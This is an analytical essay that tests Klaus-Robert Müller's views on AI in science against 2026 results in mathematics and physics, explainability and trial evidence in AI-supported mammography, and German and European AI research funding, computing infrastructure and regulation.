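Müller's statement that AI creates new knowledge looked cautious a year later. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. It implies that waves can focus very strongly only briefly. According to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, human mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. The models proved it in every dimension using a newly constructed differential equation. By the next day there was also a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

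The result weakens his description of AI as a supporting tool. His example was a mathematician using AI to find a better proof, but here the models found the proof and outside mathematicians became involved afterwards. It also shows that AI can produce new knowledge without explainable AI methods, since Lean checked the argument and nobody needed to examine the network that produced it.

People still had to make sense of the results. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI described its manuscripts as "raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. A Lean proof shows that a result is correct, but not necessarily why. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen made this complaint about another of the company's proofs, whose most interesting idea was buried deep in the paper.

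Formal proof also leaves people a task that requires the foundations Müller wants them to learn. The computer checks whether a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but a person has to check that this statement means the same as the original problem. OpenAI released results on 372 open problems on 6 October. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals. Three proofs had already been withdrawn and 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal in advanced mathematics.

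*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with experts more directly, by testing AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in physics, most of which a world expert could do in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3. Several more of its answers had seemed wrong at first, but the experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model's answers matched the corrected versions.

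"Not at all" is therefore no longer a good answer to whether AI outsmarts humans at well-defined calculations. It is still easier to defend for research as a whole, because people chose the 50 problems and left out important open questions. Chandra and colleagues also say that, in their experience, agents are bad at choosing which problems to work on and at switching to an easier but equally interesting question when they get stuck, though they present this only as an impression.

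Their study supports Müller on training but also raises a difficulty. Two weaker models used formulas for five dimensions in a problem that had only four, an error that a beginner might miss and an expert would probably notice. But the experts' mistakes show that a good grounding doesn't guarantee correct judgement. AI can also now solve the kind of problem that supervisors used to give students as a first research project. Chandra and colleagues think such projects are now suitable only if everyone understands that they are for practice. Müller's statement about foundations doesn't address how students should acquire them once the traditional exercises no longer produce new results.

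STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has responded to a similar concern by requiring everyone who submits a paper to its 2027 meeting to include a video explaining their work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. The organisers worry that such authors couldn't answer basic questions after a talk. The previous two meetings received about 800 submissions each, and the public list for 2027 has 1,665.

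This supports Müller's view that researchers need to understand their field, though the video mainly tests whether authors can explain a result, not whether it is correct. But it counts against his description of AI as a supporting tool, because if someone can use AI to solve a problem they don't understand, the AI has done more than assist.

Scientists' everyday use of AI is closer to what Müller described. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists using ChatGPT in *Science at the Frontier*. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or changes after about a third of their requests, and more often when a task required greater expertise. The study comes from OpenAI and covers only its own product. Scientists may also have checked answers outside the chat.

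The results in mathematics and physics came from general-purpose models, not from specialised ones such as SO3LR. This makes Müller's emphasis on models built for particular sciences less convincing for problems that people can state in words and symbols. Simulating a million atoms is different, because a language model would still have to run a simulation program.

### Explanation or proof of benefit in medicine

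People disagree about whether doctors and patients should trust a medical AI system because someone can explain its decisions or because a study has shown that it helps. Müller himself stresses the danger of systems that use false cues and the value of an AI tool "sitting at the table" with doctors. BIFOLD and the Hector Fellow Academy go further in their descriptions of his work, saying that transparency is essential for trust in diagnoses and treatment. The best argument for their claim is that a doctor who can see what a recommendation depends on has a chance to reject a bad one before it harms a patient.

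The philosopher Alex John London argued against requiring explanations in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), partly through the familiar comparison with medicines such as lithium, which work for poorly understood reasons. He added that plausible theories have misled doctors. London therefore wants evidence that a system is accurate and reliable for a specific task. Insisting on an explanation could mean choosing a less accurate system, which would harm patients.

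Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam criticised the explanations themselves in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). Like Rudin, they object that a heatmap shows which part of an image mattered but not why. On a chest X-ray, the reason could be signs of pneumonia or just the edge of the heart. The doctor has to guess, and may assume that the model used the feature a doctor would use. The researchers accept that explanations can help developers find faults, but recommend thorough testing instead for decisions about individual patients.

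*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports one such test, a Swedish trial of 105,934 women randomly assigned to breast screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and helped them find cancers. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer received a negative result.

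The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a negative screening and the next scheduled one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (uncertainty range 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand that AI should not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the upper end of the range is just below that limit. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, but not that it reduced interval cancers.

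The percentages also work out to about 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.0 without it. That difference is 1.4 per 1,000, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Only longer follow-up can show how much finding them helped the women.

According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the system, Transpara, gives radiologists a risk score from 1 to 10 for each examination, marks suspicious areas and scores each area from 1 to 100. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis* adds that the marks cover calcium deposits and abnormal soft tissue. A radiologist can look at a marked area and disagree, but the system doesn't show which features made the area suspicious. The manufacturer also keeps the detailed training data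 secret.

The trial supports London's position, because the system helped without giving reasons. It doesn't show that radiologists would have done as well with the risk score alone. The two groups differed in the score, the marks and the number of radiologists, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Another trial could test this by giving some radiologists the marks and others only the score.

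A randomised trial is better evidence than a convincing explanation for whether similar screening programmes should introduce this system. It measures what happens to patients, including the effect of radiologists trusting the system too much or too little. But its findings apply to one version of the software in one country's programme. It can't show whether a particular woman's result is right, or whether the system relies on a cue that would disappear with a new scanner.

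Repeating the trial for every update would be slow. The women joined between April 2021 and December 2022, and the results on interval cancers appeared in January 2026. Between trials, hospitals need quicker ways to notice that a system has become worse. The most direct way is to compare its answers with later diagnoses, and explanations can help engineers find the cause.

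## How German and European AI research should be organised

Müller gave his fullest account of research policy in *We could achieve much more!*, an interview published in the German technology magazine VDE dialog on 1 July 2022. He argued that Germany should pay for many more AI professors and then let researchers choose their own topics and partners. BIFOLD moved from temporary project grants to permanent funding the same day.

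### Money and the comparison with Montreal

Müller said Germany could hold its own in AI research and had produced many important ideas, but that it led only in proportion to its resources. The interviewer had begun with the common saying that Germany leads the world in research but is bad at making money from it, and Müller rejected the first half. Leaving aside China and the US, which spend on another scale, he said colleagues in Montreal received "at least ten times as much funding as we do here in Berlin".

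The interview doesn't contain enough detail to verify this, because Müller gave no amounts, named no institutions in Montreal and didn't make clear which Berlin budget he meant. idw's *Millionenförderung von Bund und Land für KI-Leuchtturm in Berlin* puts federal funding for BIFOLD at over €32 million for 2019 to 2022, roughly €8 million a year. According to BIFOLD's *Multi-Million funding for AI research “Made In Berlin”*, the permanent budget is €22 million a year, half from the federal government and half from the state of Berlin.

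Ten times the old federal funding would be about €80 million a year. Ten times the new budget would be €220 million, which is more than twice the €100 million a year that Germany's five university AI centres receive together. Müller's ratio is easier to believe if he was thinking of the old grants, and it may no longer hold.

Federal spending on AI is also larger than the budgets of these centres. The federal government's *Bilanz des ersten Regierungsjahres der Bundesministerin für Forschung, Technologie und Raumfahrt* (2026), an answer to parliamentary questions from the Green Party, puts the research ministry's direct spending on AI in 2025 at about €204 million, excluding some programmes that cover several technologies. The ministry couldn't spend everything it had planned, partly because some funds became available late in the year. According to a Deutscher Bundestag document, the government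 has promised at least €18 billion by 2029 for its technology programme, the Hightech Agenda, in which AI is one of six key technologies.

### Professors and graduates

Müller's main demand was for more professors. He said a top American university might have a hundred AI professors, while Berlin had only a handful. A handful of professors can train only a few specialists, and industry competes for them, so not enough people are left to turn AI into profitable products.

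BIFOLD has grown since then. idw's *Die Kompetenzzentren im Überblick*, from about 2022, listed just over 70 scientists at the institute. In December 2025 BIFOLD had more than 200 researchers in 14 groups, though the two counts may not include the same kinds of staff. It had filled five new professorships, four at TU Berlin and one at the Charité hospital, and was advertising three more. Eight new professorships are a lot for a city that had a handful, but far fewer than a hundred.

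Müller also said that hardly anyone in Germany taught the subject. BIFOLD's *More AI for Berlin* gives a different impression, at least of introductory teaching. In 2022, about 1,800 students a year attended TU Berlin's introductory lecture on data management and machine learning. The two projects that preceded BIFOLD had trained more than 160 doctoral candidates and 420 master's students over several years. A lecturer can teach hundreds of people but a doctoral supervisor can supervise only a few, so the shortage of professors probably matters most for advanced training.

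More professors would take years to have an effect. Kristian Kersting, who leads machine learning research at TU Darmstadt, said at a press briefing in March 2021 that Germany couldn't wait one or two generations and needed to train people who already had jobs. The construction company Hochtief had asked his team whether it could train 10,000 people (Science Media Center Germany, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, 2021).

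Graduates can also leave Germany. Antonio Krüger, who heads the research centre DFKI, said at the same briefing that many good German AI researchers were working in Silicon Valley or Asia. If that continues, some of the money for new professorships will go towards training staff for foreign companies. Müller recognised the problem among people who want to start a business and blamed investors for it.

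### Investors

Müller said most German investors are about as daring as "a small-town bank", haven't understood the "venture" in venture capital, and invest much less than Americans do. He said Germany also lacks the professional management needed to support a start-up through all its early stages. His exception was BioNTech, which developed a COVID-19 vaccine with Pfizer and which he said worked because the Strüngmann brothers were willing to risk their money.

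He offered no figures for this. BIFOLD credits his group with more than 20 start-ups and over 500 jobs in Berlin, or about 25 jobs per company. That fits his complaint that Germans can found companies but struggle to make them big. It doesn't show that investors are the reason, since many start-ups stay small everywhere and some of the group's may have created jobs outside Berlin.

Müller has support from a more recent debate. In *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026) commented on a deal between the German government and the American chipmaker Nvidia. Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI in Deggendorf, said that capital, entrepreneurship and better conditions for business mattered more than computing power. He wants insurance companies to have more freedom to invest in venture capital. He also called for less regulation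 and cheaper energy, neither of which Müller had mentioned.

The federal government wants four times as many AI start-ups as in 2025, according to the research ministry's AI plan, *Roadmap Künstliche Intelligenz* (BMFTR, 2026). But when members of parliament asked how much private money the Hightech Agenda had attracted in its first year, the government answered that it was too early to say.

### Theory and practice

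Müller called the debate over whether Germany does too much theory and too little application "utter nonsense". He said a new idea at the carmaker Daimler takes five or ten years to reach a new generation of vehicles, while a new algorithm at Amazon can be in use within two weeks. In his view, universities should concentrate on a solid theoretical basis because good theory in AI becomes useful quickly.

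Matthias Bethge, director of the Tübingen AI Center, made a similar point at the 2021 briefing. His group studies how a machine can learn to recognise an object from very few pictures. A company spun out of the group uses the same technology to find faulty parts in factories, where there are often only a few pictures of each fault.

But Amazon is a favourable example, because it already runs the service, has the data and can change its own software whenever it likes. A hospital can't use a diagnostic method such as Müller's for breast cancer until the method is certified. Glauner sees Germany's best opportunities in industrial AI and robotics, where a mistake can stop a production line or injure someone. Those fields are closer to Daimler's business than to Amazon's, so Germany may need more help with application than Müller's comparison implies.

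His own institute, BIFOLD, provides some of that help. When it received permanent funding, he said it was developing "structures and open platforms for knowledge and technology transfer".

### Coordination or competition

The interviewer also asked about the government's plan for an office to coordinate the national AI centres. Müller replied that politicians didn't have to tell researchers to cooperate. Researchers already did so because the other centres had good people, and a partner in Tokyo or Stanford could be just as useful as one in Munich. He also didn't mind if two German teams worked on the same problem. He said that each team wants to be first, which keeps both energetic, and that sometimes they realise they would solve the problem sooner together.

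A simple calculation shows when he is right. If two teams work independently and each has a 40% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. The benefit shrinks if both try the same approach, because they will tend to fail together. It disappears if the project costs more than either team has. Two teams with €50 million each can't train a model that costs €80 million, but one team with €100 million can.

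Kersting's proposals at the 2021 briefing mostly concerned funders. Several ministries had their own AI funds, and he wanted a single ministry for digital matters and AI to bring some order to this. Müller's objection doesn't apply to this proposal, since a single ministry could still let researchers compete. Germany has had a federal digital ministry since May 2025, but the research ministry still publishes the national AI roadmap.

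Kersting also wanted a "CERN" for AI, either in one place or spread over several. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where many countries share machines that none of them would build alone. This is harder to reconcile with Müller's approach, because someone has to decide who may use the machines. Müller called competition between groups, alone or in alliances, "the only way to create new knowledge". But groups also compete at CERN. Two large teams, ATLAS and CMS, built separate detectors on the same accelerator, which governments had planned and paid for together, and in 2012 both teams announced that they had found the Higgs boson.

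Krüger thought Europe perhaps didn't need a CERN for AI. He preferred an alliance of a few top institutions that could attract talent from around the world, and he opposed spreading money thinly across the continent. He also wanted closer cooperation with France and official support for ELLIS and CLAIRE, two networks that researchers had founded.

Of the three, Bethge was closest to Müller. He said politicians should attract the best people and remove bureaucratic obstacles rather than decide which technical problems to solve. But he also admired DeepMind, OpenAI and Canada's Vector Institute for organising research differently from universities, with researchers and programmers working closely together. He said Germany had nothing like that yet. Müller's additional professorships would mostly add conventional university research groups.

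The German centres do exchange results, as Müller said. BIFOLD's *All Hands Meeting 2023 of the AI Competence Centers in Berlin* describes a two-day meeting of all five university centres and the DFKI. By then the centres had become a publicly funded national network, so the meeting isn't good evidence of whether they would exchange results without government encouragement.

### People or computing power

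In the 2022 interview Müller asked for money, professors and braver investors, but didn't mention computing power. Around the same time he said BIFOLD aimed to use large datasets and models as efficiently as possible.

Kersting considered computing power essential to attracting good researchers, who couldn't do their work without it. He said officials had refused a €30 million request for computing infrastructure while giving millions to quantum computers, which might not pay off for ten or twenty years. He also thought Germany should build large language models itself, because developers learn things from the engineering that no paper describes. Krüger agreed that Germany was short of computing power but wanted AI specialists to run the machines. He thought Germany tended to leave such projects to its traditional computing centres, which approach problems differently.

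The federal government has since moved much closer to Kersting's position. In September 2025 it opened JUPITER in Jülich, Europe's first exascale computer, which can do at least a billion billion calculations per second. It is adding an "AI factory" there to give researchers and companies computing power and support, and is helping to pay for another in Stuttgart. Four service centres offer smaller companies computing power and advice. In its roadmap, the research ministry also plans a much larger "AI gigafactory" and at least three European laboratories that develop leading models.

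Kersting's complaint about quantum computers is still partly justified, since the ministry spent about €239 million on quantum technologies in 2025, more than it spent directly on AI. Müller has more reason to be disappointed by the roadmap. It sets no target for new AI professorships, probably in part because the German states, not the federal government, run most universities.

The Nvidia deal, announced on 19 October 2026, added to the emphasis on computing. The government reportedly plans to invest at least €100 million to bring the company's chips to Germany. Björn Ommer, who leads a computer vision group at LMU Munich, called the deal a necessary bridge because a country can't shape AI independently unless it runs its own computers, even if the chips come from the US at first. He also warned that leading language models need far more resources than models for other kinds of data, so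 Europe should choose carefully where to compete.

Müller's own research shows that choosing between people and computers is partly a false choice. His group's molecular model SO3LR is small, but producing its training data took a great deal of computing. Hiring more professors would not be enough for this kind of work, which needs both powerful computers and people who understand the chemistry.

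### Europe, regulation and industry

Müller helped found ELLIS in 2018. In a statement published by ELLIS, he called the network a "wake-up call to European policy makers" and said AI required large investments. In TU Berlin's press release *KI-Forschung* (2020), he welcomed the chance to help improve the networking and coordination of European AI research. The release also says this research should be coordinated at European level, but a missing quotation mark makes it unclear whether those are his words or the press office's.

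This is compatible with what he said in 2022, because researchers set up ELLIS themselves, before it had public support, and each unit applies to join. Krüger complained in 2021 that neither ELLIS nor CLAIRE had direct official backing, but Cyber Valley's *BMBF establishes ELLIS as the European networking platform for AI researchers* reports that the German research ministry has since adopted the network.

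Müller has otherwise said little publicly about Europe. He has not taken a detailed position on European technological sovereignty or on particular rules in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

In Müller's 2025 interview with the Leopoldina, the interviewer pointed out that the EU's rules had been almost ready when ChatGPT appeared, and that lawmakers then had to revise them. Müller compared regulation to cybersecurity, where people would laugh at anyone who claimed to have solved the problem for good. "It's a process," he said, and one always has to adapt to new circumstances.

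The Act fits this description. It entered into force in August 2024 with obligations that apply in stages, and the European Commission proposed changes in November 2025, before many of those obligations had taken effect. When Science Media Center Germany held a briefing on the law in early 2026, the German government had not yet published its expected bill to implement it. Müller's comparison with cybersecurity doesn't settle what the rules should require, because cybersecurity also has firm duties, such as reporting serious attacks, alongside constant updates.

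Asked whether the Leopoldina could keep up with AI, Müller questioned whether an academy had to move as fast as technology companies. He said its job was reflection and fundamental ideas, and "those don't get better if they are fast". But Thomas Lengauer, who organised the academy's 2025 assembly with him, described the Leopoldina as caught between depth and speed. He recalled that it had issued rapid statements during the pandemic, though he didn't think AI created the same time pressure.

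Müller's two answers are in tension. If lawmakers have to keep adapting the rules, they need advice before each revision, and even careful advice is of little use afterwards. An academy could deal with this by studying lasting questions slowly and answering urgent ones in short statements, as the Leopoldina did in the pandemic.

The interviewer then noted that the new American administration didn't want any barriers to AI. Müller warned against setting academia against industry and said many people in companies "have ethical principles and want their products to be safe". He saw this first-hand during two sabbaticals at Google. But the question was about a government that rejected limits, and he didn't say what should happen when a company's employees want to delay a product and its managers want to release it before a competitor does.
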